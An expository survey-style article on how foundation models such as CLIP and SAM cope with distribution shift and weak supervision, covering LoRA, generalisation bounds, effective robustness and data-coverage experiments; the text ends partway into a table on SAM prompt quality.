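# Robustness of foundation models to distribution shift, weak supervision and malicious attacks

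## Foundation models and the claim that they fail in the open world

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on very large and varied data, then used for many different purposes. The language models behind chatbots are foundation models, and so are many systems that label photographs, outline objects in images or generate video. Robustness is how well such a model maintains its performance when the conditions of use differ from those of training. For example, photographs may come from a different kind of camera, a user may give a vague or mistaken instruction, or an attacker may alter the input to cause an error.

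The term "foundation model" comes from a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which defines it as a model that learns from broad data and then serves, after some adaptation, for a wide range of "downstream" tasks, meaning the jobs people want done. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because the model is incomplete on its own and developers build on it. Adapted versions inherit the model's defects, so if several critical systems use the same model, one weakness can make them all fail at once. Repairs spread the same way, which is much of the appeal of fixing the foundation model instead of fixing one task at a time.

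### Pretraining and adaptation

The first, large training run is called pretraining. It is usually self-supervised, meaning the training task comes from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. For a language model, the training program hides a word, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right word more probable next time. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text.

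Adaptation is any later step that fits the model to a task. The lightest method is prompting, which changes nothing inside the model. A developer can also train a linear classifier on the model's internal output, or insert small trainable modules, called adapters, between frozen layers. The heaviest method is full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter on examples of the task. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning (worked examples placed in the prompt), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the usual methods.

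Full fine-tuning gets expensive quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a separate fine-tuned copy for each task means storing 175 billion numbers each time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is still in wide use. Most of a network's parameters sit in weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply a layer's input. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a correction BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, so that for an input x the layer computes

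h = W₀x + BAx.

Hu and colleagues found that a rank r of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where d can be as high as 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while at r = 4, B and A together have only about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. With r = 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Recent variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026) keep the same formula.

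### Two running examples: CLIP and SAM

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes an image and a list of texts and scores how well each text fits the image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. To get broad coverage, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of images and texts that occurred together and lowers it for the roughly one billion mismatched combinations.

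To sort pet photographs into 37 breeds with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per breed, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." (The last words help because "boxer" alone could also mean an athlete.) CLIP embeds the sentences and the photograph, and the nearest sentence gives the label. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the user supplies no labelled pet photographs. CLIP's accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, averaged 93.5% across the breeds. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories of photograph, it reached 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples.

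SAM, the Segment Anything Model from Meta, outlines objects in an image without naming them. It takes an image and a prompt that indicates an object, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to that object. The prompt can be a few points, a box or a rough mask. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built SAM from a large image encoder, which runs once per image, and a light prompt encoder and mask decoder, which together process each new prompt in about 50 milliseconds. A click on a shirt might indicate the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns up to three masks, each with a confidence score.

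Masks are much scarcer on the web than captions, so the team had to make its own training data. Professional annotators first outlined objects with the help of an early SAM. As the team retrained the model on the growing collection, the time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the last stage, SAM generated masks without annotators, prompted with a 32 by 32 grid of points on each image. The released dataset, SA-1B, has 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion machine-made masks. A developer who already has a program that draws boxes around cats can pass each box to SAM and get the cat's outline without training anything new.

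A predicted outline can be partly right, so the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU) rather than accuracy. IoU is the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the number that lie in either. If each mask covers 1,000 pixels and they share 800, the IoU is 800/1,200, or about 0.67, which is a stricter score than the 80% overlap. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all test masks.

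The mIoU can be misleading when a prompt is vague. If the annotator outlined a whole person and SAM outlined only the shirt, the score is low even if the shirt's outline is perfect. Mintun and colleagues gave SAM a single point per object on 23 datasets and compared it with RITM, a strong earlier tool for segmenting by clicks. SAM's most confident mask scored higher than RITM's on 16 of the datasets. When they instead used whichever of SAM's three masks best matched the annotator's, SAM scored higher on all 23. A low mIoU from a sparse prompt can therefore mean that SAM drew a bad outline or that it accurately outlined something the user did not have in mind.

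### What the usual guarantee covers

A model generalises if it does well on data it was not trained on. Let the loss be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the model is on one example. The expected loss L(h) of a model h is its average loss over all possible examples, weighted by their probability. We cannot compute L(h) itself, only the average loss L̂(h) on a finite sample of n examples.

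The link between the two is a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies to a model fixed before the sample is drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. So if a classifier gets 10% of those images wrong, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 11.2%. If the developer chooses the model after looking at the data, as in training, the bound needs another term, which is larger when the chosen model has a lower probability under a prior fixed before seeing the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives this version of the bound.

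All of this requires the sample and the future examples to come from the same distribution, with the same probabilities for every possible input and label. In the proof, each loss in the sample is an independent random draw with mean L(h), so the average of many draws settles near L(h). If future examples come from a different distribution, the sample average still settles near the old mean, not the mean loss on the future examples. Collecting more of the old data only makes the estimate of the old mean more precise.

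Foundation models strain this condition by design, because they involve two or three distributions from the start. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts poverty from satellite images. Its developers might pretrain it on unlabelled images from the whole world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. The inequality covers only the step from a sample of Nigerian examples to Nigeria as a whole, not the steps from the world's images to the Nigerian task or from Nigeria to Malawi. Bommasani and colleagues consider the core theoretical problem of the field to be explaining why a low pretraining loss should lead to good results on a different distribution.

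### The open world

Most machine learning also assumes, often without stating it, that the classes in the training and test data are fixed beforehand and that no others exist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this the closed set assumption. Under it, a classifier trained on cats and dogs treats every input as a cat or a dog. In an "open world", the assumption fails. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as a test set whose classes include all the training classes and some new ones. One of its examples is a model trained on existing lung data and then applied to COVID-19 cases.

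Writers on foundation models use "open world" more loosely, for any setting in which nobody can list the inputs, tasks and opponents in advance. The phrase has that meaning from here on. CLIP relaxes the closed-set assumption but does not remove it. A user can add a class by typing its name, but if the list contains only 37 breeds of cat and dog, CLIP will still rank those breeds when given a photograph of a rabbit. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP can choose only among the concepts it is given.

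This definition makes robustness hard to test, because every benchmark contains a finite set of cases and a good score is evidence about those cases. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that no collection of unusual training examples can cover every distribution a model might encounter. A claim of robustness in the open world therefore needs a wide range of tests and a reason to expect the results to hold beyond them.

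### The expectation in 2021

Not long ago, researchers hoped that foundation models would remedy poor robustness. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that these models held "substantial promise as a general-purpose robustness intervention for distribution shifts". Most earlier interventions had worked only on narrow kinds of shift. Pretraining on very broad data seemed to help across many, presumably because it leaves less of the world outside the training distribution. The group's leading example was CLIP, which matches a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 76% accuracy but scored 35 percentage points higher on ImageNet Sketch, which has drawings instead of photographs.

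In the Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that foundation models would be no panacea for misleading correlations in the training data (cows that nearly always stand on grass) or for facts that change with time. They saw little gain against worst-case adversarial changes to the input. Radford and colleagues were blunter about their own model, CLIP. They described it as an attempt to get around brittle generalisation by training on so much data that everything counts as familiar, and they called that "a naive assumption". Their counterexample was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with almost no counterpart among the 400 million training images. CLIP scored 88% on it, below a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. Five years after the Stanford report, Yang and colleagues, including Bommasani, still describe foundation models as limited by their training data in open-world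 settings.

### The claim in four premises

Foundation models had been seen as a remedy for poor robustness, but by March 2025 they were being treated as needing a remedy themselves. *OCRT* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the position that these models lose much of their ability to generalise when they meet "distribution shifts, weak supervision, or malicious attacks in the open world". It proposes a method that breaks an image into objects and reasons about how they relate.

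This does not flatly contradict the 2021 view, because the comparisons differ. Bommasani and colleagues compared CLIP with a model trained on one dataset and found that CLIP's performance dropped less under distribution shift. Tang and colleagues examine how far a foundation model falls short on unfamiliar or adversarial data, which can be a long way even if the model outperforms its predecessors.

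The claim also covers less than its wording suggests. Tang and colleagues use "foundation models" to mean only image models and image-text models, represented by SAM and CLIP. They test SAM under distribution shift and with imprecise prompts, and CLIP under attack. They don't test either model under all three conditions, so the paper assumes the grouping more than it tests it.

Their argument rests on four premises, which can stand or fall separately:

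1. Performance falls sharply under distribution shift, weak supervision and malicious attack. The next three sections take these failures one at a time and look at how large the fall is and what it is measured against.

2. The three failures belong together, as forms of a single difficulty with "out-of-domain data". They might share a cause, or they might share only a symptom, a lower score. A section of its own deals with this question, since a single remedy makes much more sense if the cause is shared.

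3. Most existing remedies fit one task or one model. Tang and colleagues point to methods that align SAM's masks, which have nothing to work on in CLIP because CLIP produces no masks. LoRA complicates the picture, since it fits almost any network. But LoRA is only an economical way to change a model, and the training objective still decides what the change achieves. The sections on fine-tuning and on domain generalisation (training on several kinds of data so as to cope with a new kind) test this premise.

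4. A universal remedy is possible, and it can move from one foundation model to another. This is the most ambitious of the four, and success on two models would not settle it. The section on two proposed universal remedies examines candidates, and the one after it asks how much of a fix's benefit survives the move to a different model.

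## Distribution shift when the training data is the web

A distribution shift is a difference between P, the distribution of the examples a model learned from, and Q, the distribution it meets in use. If L_P(h) is the expected loss of a model h under P and L_Q(h) is its expected loss under Q, then

L_Q(h) = L_P(h) + Δ(h),

where Δ(h) is whatever the change of distribution costs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in estimating L_P(h) but puts no limit on Δ(h). For a model trained on the web there is a further difficulty, which is that hardly anyone knows exactly what P was.

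### Inputs, labels and the rule between them

Each example pairs an input x with a label y, and a shift can alter either of them or the relation between them.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(x) differs from Q(x), but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. A hospital that buys a new scanner gets images with a different grain and contrast, but the correct diagnosis for any given image doesn't change. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while P(x | y), the look of each class, stays the same. If flu goes from 2% of a clinic's patients to 20%, its symptoms are the same as before, but a classifier trained at the old rate will miss too many borderline cases. In concept shift, the rule P(y | x) itself changes. If a website bans a kind of post it used to allow, its moderation model will keep approving those posts until someone retrains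 it.

Real shifts seldom fit these types exactly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that these names are diagnoses that need checking; calling a shift covariate shift, for example, helps only if P(y | x) is stable. Drawings of ImageNet's classes come close to pure covariate shift, since a sketch of a zebra is still labeled a zebra.

### A bound on the damage

Without some link between P and Q, no guarantee about performance on Q is possible. Zhao proves this with two worlds that give one kind of input opposite labels and agree about every other input. That kind of input occurs under Q but never under P, so the training data are identical in both worlds and any learner produces the same model in both. In at least one of the worlds, that model gets at least half of the new inputs wrong.

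The best-known result that does supply a link comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010). It concerns classifiers with two possible labels, chosen from some fixed class H. Write ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) for the error rates of a classifier h under the two distributions. Then for every h in H,

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + D + λ.

The divergence D measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q. D is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of classifiers in H. Computing it requires no labels.

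The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, that is, the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions. Concept shift can cause this, and making the inputs look more alike will not fix it.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint predictor. The predictor h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or h disagrees with h*, so ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus the rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds the rate of disagreement under P by at most D. Under P, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ = ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*).

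As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier gets 5% of photographs wrong. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs most between photographs and drawings disagrees on 3% of photographs and 25% of drawings, so D is 22 percentage points. The best joint predictor gets 2% of photographs and 4% of drawings wrong, so λ is 6 points. The classifier's error on drawings is then at most 5 + 22 + 6 = 33%. It may be far lower, since the bound allows for the worst case.

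A developer can measure ε_P(h) and estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on labels from Q, which the developer usually lacks. Zhao also points out that training a model to make photographs and drawings indistinguishable inside the network reduces D, but raises λ if the training discards details on which the label depends.

Broad pretraining could lower D in two ways. The model might learn to represent a photographed dog and a drawn dog similarly, even though it has seen few drawings. Or the training set might contain plenty of drawings, in which case drawings are part of P and little shift remains. A good score on drawings could result from either.

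### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on sketches as well. Researchers have plotted several hundred models with ImageNet accuracy on one axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the other, and the points tend to fall along a line. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's height above that line:

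effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − the accuracy that the line predicts from unshifted data.

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that models trained on ImageNet follow the line

sketch accuracy = 0.8 × ImageNet accuracy − 30 points.

A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should then score 30% on sketches. If it scores 50%, its effective robustness is 20 points. A second model, with 85% on ImageNet and 38% on sketches, is exactly on the line. It scores 8 points higher on sketches than a typical 75% model, but its effective robustness is zero because its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts the whole improvement. If a 75% model lost no accuracy under the shift, it would also score 75% on sketches, and its effective robustness would be 45 points.

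CLIP beats a ResNet by 35 points on ImageNet Sketch, although the two tie on ImageNet itself. If that ResNet is typical of ImageNet-trained models, the whole lead counts as effective robustness.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research using these plots, which found that changing the architecture, training algorithm or amount of data mostly moves a model along the line, while changing the source of the pretraining data can lift it off the line. Effective robustness is therefore useful for comparing datasets, because it removes much of the influence of model size and training time.

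### What "unseen" means when nobody has seen all of P

The plots compare accuracy on two test sets without requiring anyone to decide which one resembles the training data. Nguyen and colleagues adopt the measure for this reason, since it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for a model trained on a general scrape of the web. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so outsiders cannot check how many of the images are sketches.

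A foundation model also has more than one training distribution. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that accounts for this. Training has K stages, and each stage k has its own distribution D⁽ᵏ⁾. An input is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under D⁽ᵏ⁾ by a stated criterion, such as having a probability below a threshold τ_k. It is OOD for the model if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task.

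Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining covered a great deal of code, so the request falls within the pretraining distribution. Instruction tuning, the later training on pairs of instructions and good responses, may have included nothing like it. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and training it on more code would be the wrong fix. A single distribution P for all the training data would not separate the two stages, so it could show only that the request was unusual.

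Wang and colleagues also sort the stages by how much anyone can know about them. A stage is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. The pretraining of a commercial model usually belongs to one of the last two groups. This limits what the definition can do in practice. It tells a researcher what to ask about an input, but for many models the answer will be a guess, and the definition leaves open how to compute the probability of a photograph under "the web". (The paper goes on to argue that no adjustment of a model's parameters can cover every such input, a claim for the section on universal remedies.)

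*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured shift relative to the data used for instruction tuning. It tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two open models that answer questions about images, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The baseline was a set of questions and images similar to the models' instruction-tuning data. The experiments then changed the images, the text or both. For the text changes, GPT-4 translated the questions into German, Korean, Hindi and other languages. Each model was tested on 34 synthetic and 27 natural shifts, and GPT-4 judged how often its answers beat a reference answer. This win rate fell as the distance from the baseline grew, and it fell further when images and text shifted together.

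Oh and colleagues also proposed a counterpart of effective robustness for free-form answers. It uses mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals about its question. The raw value depends on the subject, because answers about medicine, for example, use a narrower vocabulary than answers about any topic. They therefore subtract the mutual information between the questions and the reference answers. They prove an upper bound on the drop in this corrected score, which depends on how far the images, text and outputs have shifted.

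Their experiment cannot show which stage of training caused the drops. Hindi is scarcer than English both on the web and in instruction data, so Hindi questions probably differ from most of the training data in both stages. The LLaVA models date from 2023 and 2024, so although the direction of the trend is informative, the size of the drops does not indicate how large they would be for the frontier models of late 2026.

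### Why CLIP copes with drawings

CLIP is trained on far more data than an ImageNet classifier, learns from sentences instead of category labels, uses a contrastive objective (which compares matched and mismatched pairs), and draws its images from all over the web. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tried to separate how each difference affects robustness. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Fang's group attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to its diverse training distribution and only slightly to the other factors. However, Fang's group compared just two datasets, one of which had fewer than a million images.

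Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six public sources of images with text, including YFCC (Flickr photographs), RedCaps (Reddit posts), Shutterstock (stock images) and LAION (web images with descriptive text from their pages). They trained CLIP models on up to 15 million image-text pairs from each source. On ImageNet-V2, a careful remake of ImageNet's test set, models from every source followed the same trend. On the other shifts, results depended heavily on the source, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock was best for sketches, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

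Mixing training data from two sources did not combine their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Effective robustness was still in between when a model was trained on all 30 million pairs, which included as much LAION data as the LAION-only model had used.

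This result is compatible with the idea that robustness comes from training on the right data, even though the model with 30 million pairs was trained on all of the LAION model's data. Effective robustness is measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, so extra data that help more with photographs than with sketches will lower it, even if accuracy on sketches goes up. The result does rule out the idea that adding sources always adds robustness.

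So the data matter, but "diverse" is vague. A more specific explanation is coverage, meaning that CLIP does well on drawings because its training set contains drawings. If so, the test sets that seemed to show generalisation to an unseen kind of image contained a kind CLIP had seen in training.

### Taking the drawings out

The coverage explanation can be tested by removing drawings from the training data and training again. In a first attempt in 2023, researchers removed images that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still generalised well, which seemed to count against the explanation. Several members of that team then noticed that their method would have kept a drawing of a different dog in the same style as a test image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, more than 11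 million images, still consisted of drawings and similar images.

For the new experiment, the researchers needed to remove a whole style of image from the training data. They took a version of LAION without near-duplicates, which had about 200 million image-text pairs, and divided the images by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as "renditions". Collages and other mixed cases counted as "ambiguous". One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest of the dataset.

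Even a small share of stray drawings could spoil the experiment, so they set the classifiers' thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions. The classifiers therefore also rejected most of the genuine natural images and renditions, and nearly 64% of the collection ended up as ambiguous. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The team also cleaned the usual test sets, several of which were mixed. In a sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet-Real, which is supposed to contain only photographs, 111 were renditions.

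They then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million pairs each. One was LAION-Natural. In two others, renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The last was a random sample of LAION. These are the average accuracies on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets:

| Training data | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Natural, original | Renditions, original |
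|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6% | 42.1% | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Training without renditions lowers accuracy on renditions from about 40% to 18% and barely changes accuracy on natural images. The drop looks smaller on the original test sets because some of their "renditions" are photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between LAION-Natural and random LAION at dataset sizes from 4 million pairs upwards. At every size, the model trained without renditions had around 0.4 times the accuracy of its counterpart on most rendition test sets.

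Effective robustness shows the same split. On three shifts of natural images only, the models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions), their effective robustness fell most of the way to that of ResNets trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch in 2021 may therefore have come from seeing sketches in training.

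The 18% accuracy is still far above chance, which is at most 0.5% because each test set has between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so CLIP does transfer some of what it learns from photographs to drawings. When the team added renditions to a fixed set of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The random sample of LAION did nearly as well as the sets with 13 or 16 million renditions, although by the classifiers' estimate only 8% to 14% of it, or 4.5 to 8 million images, were clear renditions. Its many ambiguous images may have helped.

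The paper's text recommends one rendition for every one to three natural images, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio. Equal numbers of each fall within both ranges.

The team did not control which objects appear in the two datasets, so LAION-Natural may lack some things that people draw more than they photograph. That can hardly explain such a large drop, because the same model did well on natural test images of largely the same categories. The classifiers probably also missed some drawings, but this would have made the drop look smaller than it is. A more serious limit is that the team tested only one kind of shift, from photographs to renditions, with one CLIP architecture and at most 57 million pairs. They expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable, which is reasonable but an extrapolation.

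This matters for inputs that the web lacks, but not for someone who only wants to sort drawings, since a model that has seen drawings is what they need. CLIP's developers reported in 2021 that it performed poorly on handwritten digits, which is what the coverage explanation predicts.

### Neighbouring styles and new combinations

Coverage in the strictest sense would mean that a model handles only the styles it has seen. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by building the training data themselves. They began with a base of mostly natural images and added other styles from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 kinds of object as clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the model, the training process and the approximate size of the dataset the same throughout.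 For the sketch test, they held back the sketches of certain classes and measured accuracy on those:

| Training data | Accuracy on held-back sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Natural images, four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

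Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. Training on varied styles can therefore improve accuracy on styles outside the training data. But the model was still 14 points less accurate than one trained on sketches of the tested classes. Some of the gain may also come from the similarity of doodles and clip art to sketches. Kempf and colleagues found that some styles helped much more than others and a few did slight harm. When doodles were the unseen style, no mixture of the other styles was enough.

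Adding sketches of some classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes, which is surprising because one would expect sketches of cats to help with sketches of dogs. The researchers suspected a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but not in general. If every training sketch shows one of certain classes, the model can learn that a sketch must be one of those. To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training images were all natural, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included other styles. Training images in a particular style can therefore mislead a model if they show the wrong set of objects, and counting those images would not reveal the problem.

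The team also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, without captions. These also became more robust as the variety of styles grew, but CLIP remained more robust. Since the data were the same, something about how CLIP learns seems to contribute to its robustness.

New combinations of familiar objects are much easier for models than new styles. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched two standard collections of captioned photographs for images whose objects had each appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never all together. They counted an object as present in a pretraining example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then tested retrieval, in which a model is given a caption and must find its image among all the others,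 or the reverse. A model succeeded if the right item was among its top ten.

CLIP models found images from captions about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones. They did slightly worse, but still well, at finding captions from images. This held for several architectures and for pretraining sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

The frequency of each object in the pretraining data predicted retrieval success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined the counts using a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product. If one object occurred a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each occurred 10,000 times. (The ordinary average would be about 500,000.) Retrieval improved steadily as the geometric mean rose, so a rare object makes a combination harder to retrieve even when the other object is common.

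This is a looser version of the coverage explanation, in which a model needs to have seen the parts often enough but not the whole. The test excluded only images whose objects had all occurred together before, so any two objects in a three-object scene may have been a familiar pair. The study also covered only which objects are present, not whether CLIP can tell a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball, which the researchers expect to be less predictable.

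### Architecture and size

If coverage were everything, the choice of network would make no difference to robustness. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, argue that it can make a large one. CLIP's image encoder is usually a transformer, which compares every patch of the image with every other patch, and they suspect that this makes it prone to latch on to misleading details. They replaced both of CLIP's encoders with Mamba networks. A Mamba network reads its input in sequence and keeps a running summary h, which it updates at each step t from the new input x:

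h_t = Āh_{t−1} + B̄x_t.

Here Ā determines how fast old information fades, and B̄ determines what new information is written in. The image version scans the patches along four paths so that each patch receives context from every direction.

Shabtay and colleagues trained this model, CLIMP, and several transformer models on the same 12 million image-text pairs. Their main result is on ImageNet-O, one of two test sets of natural images chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. CLIMP scored 49.8%, compared with 40.1% for the best of the transformers and 42.3% for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which is 167 times larger than CLIMP's training set. They take this as evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of training data.

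The comparison with LAION-2B is weaker than it looks because all the models the team trained started with image encoders pretrained on ImageNet, so 12 million pairs were not their only data. The best transformer, which started the same way, came within about two points of the LAION-2B model, so most of the catching up was not due to Mamba. Mamba's lead of nearly ten points over that transformer is more interesting, but the two models also had different text encoders. With the same text encoder as the transformer, Mamba's image encoder did slightly worse on a broad set of classification tasks. The team did not report results on the shifted datasets for that comparison.

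The claim is also weaker when judged by effective robustness. The CLIMP model that scored 49.8% on ImageNet-O beat the best transformer by an average of 1.6 points across five shifted versions of ImageNet, but by 2.8 points on ordinary ImageNet. The average gain could come entirely from being a better classifier, with ImageNet-O as the exception.

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where training-data coverage matters most, the same CLIMP model was slightly behind the transformer. The CLIMP paper suggests that transformers may cope better with a strong change of visual style. Architecture may well affect robustness to some kinds of shift, but these results give no sign that it can make up for a lack of drawings in the training data.

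Pathology offers a test of whether larger models are more robust. Pathologists examine slides of stained tissue, and a slide's appearance depends on the laboratory, the stain and the scanner. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models for such images, ranging from about 80 million to more than a billion parameters, with two older ResNets. They froze each model, trained a single linear layer on top of it for each of four tasks (most of them telling tumour from healthy tissue), and measured robustness in two ways.

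In one test they searched for the most damaging image distortion within a limit, then gradually relaxed the limit. Their index is the average AUC over all the limits. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The index was about 0.8 to 1.0 for rotation, cropping and blur. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.75 for changes of stain, and to between 0.4 and 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, which is no better than guessing on average.

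The other test imitated a move to a different hospital. The researchers grouped similar images into five clusters per class, built five folds from these clusters, trained on four folds and tested on the one left out. Every model did worse than with a random split. The mean loss of AUC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another, where the random split had been too easy because images from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. The stronger foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some of the ResNets and smaller foundation models lost up to 0.36.

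Larger models were more robust under distortion, but the gains levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and the models with over a billion did no better than good mid-sized ones. In the cluster test, the correlation between size and AUC was only 0.22, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Yajnik and colleagues also report a slight decline beyond 600 million parameters, but the confidence interval for that slope reaches zero, so a plateau is the safer interpretation.

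The researchers conclude that the quality and diversity of the training data now matter more than model size. That would fit the coverage explanation, but the benchmark did not isolate the effect of the data, because the twelve models also differ in training method and size. The researchers also kept every encoder frozen, and fine-tuning might have favoured the larger models. Their results do show that a hospital choosing among these models cannot use parameter count as a stand-in for robustness.

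## Weak supervision: coarse, sparse or wrong labels and prompts

Supervision is the information a model receives about the right answer, whether in training or in a prompt. It is weak if it is coarse, sparse or partly wrong. Researchers use the phrase for at least four different situations:

- A user gives a vague prompt, such as a few clicks on an object instead of a box around it.
- A developer adapts a model with labels that contain less than the desired output, such as boxes when the task is to draw outlines.
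- Some labels or captions in the pretraining data are wrong.
- The labels come from a teacher that is worse at the task than its student could be.

Tang and colleagues list weak supervision among the threats to foundation models. They are writing about SAM, and they mean coarse or sparse labels and prompts, not wrong ones. They adapt SAM with boxes, points or rough masks and then test it with the same kinds of prompt. This combines a problem with a remedy, because a few clicks are a poor prompt for a model in use but useful training data for a hospital that has no outlined images.

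### What a rough prompt costs SAM

The baseline scores come from Zhang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift*. They prompted a small version of SAM with the tightest box around each object, with five random points inside the object and five outside it, or with a polygon that roughly followed its outline. The table gives mIoU in percent. The figures in brackets are for SAM after fine-tuning on true masks, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

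| Images | Box | Points | Polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
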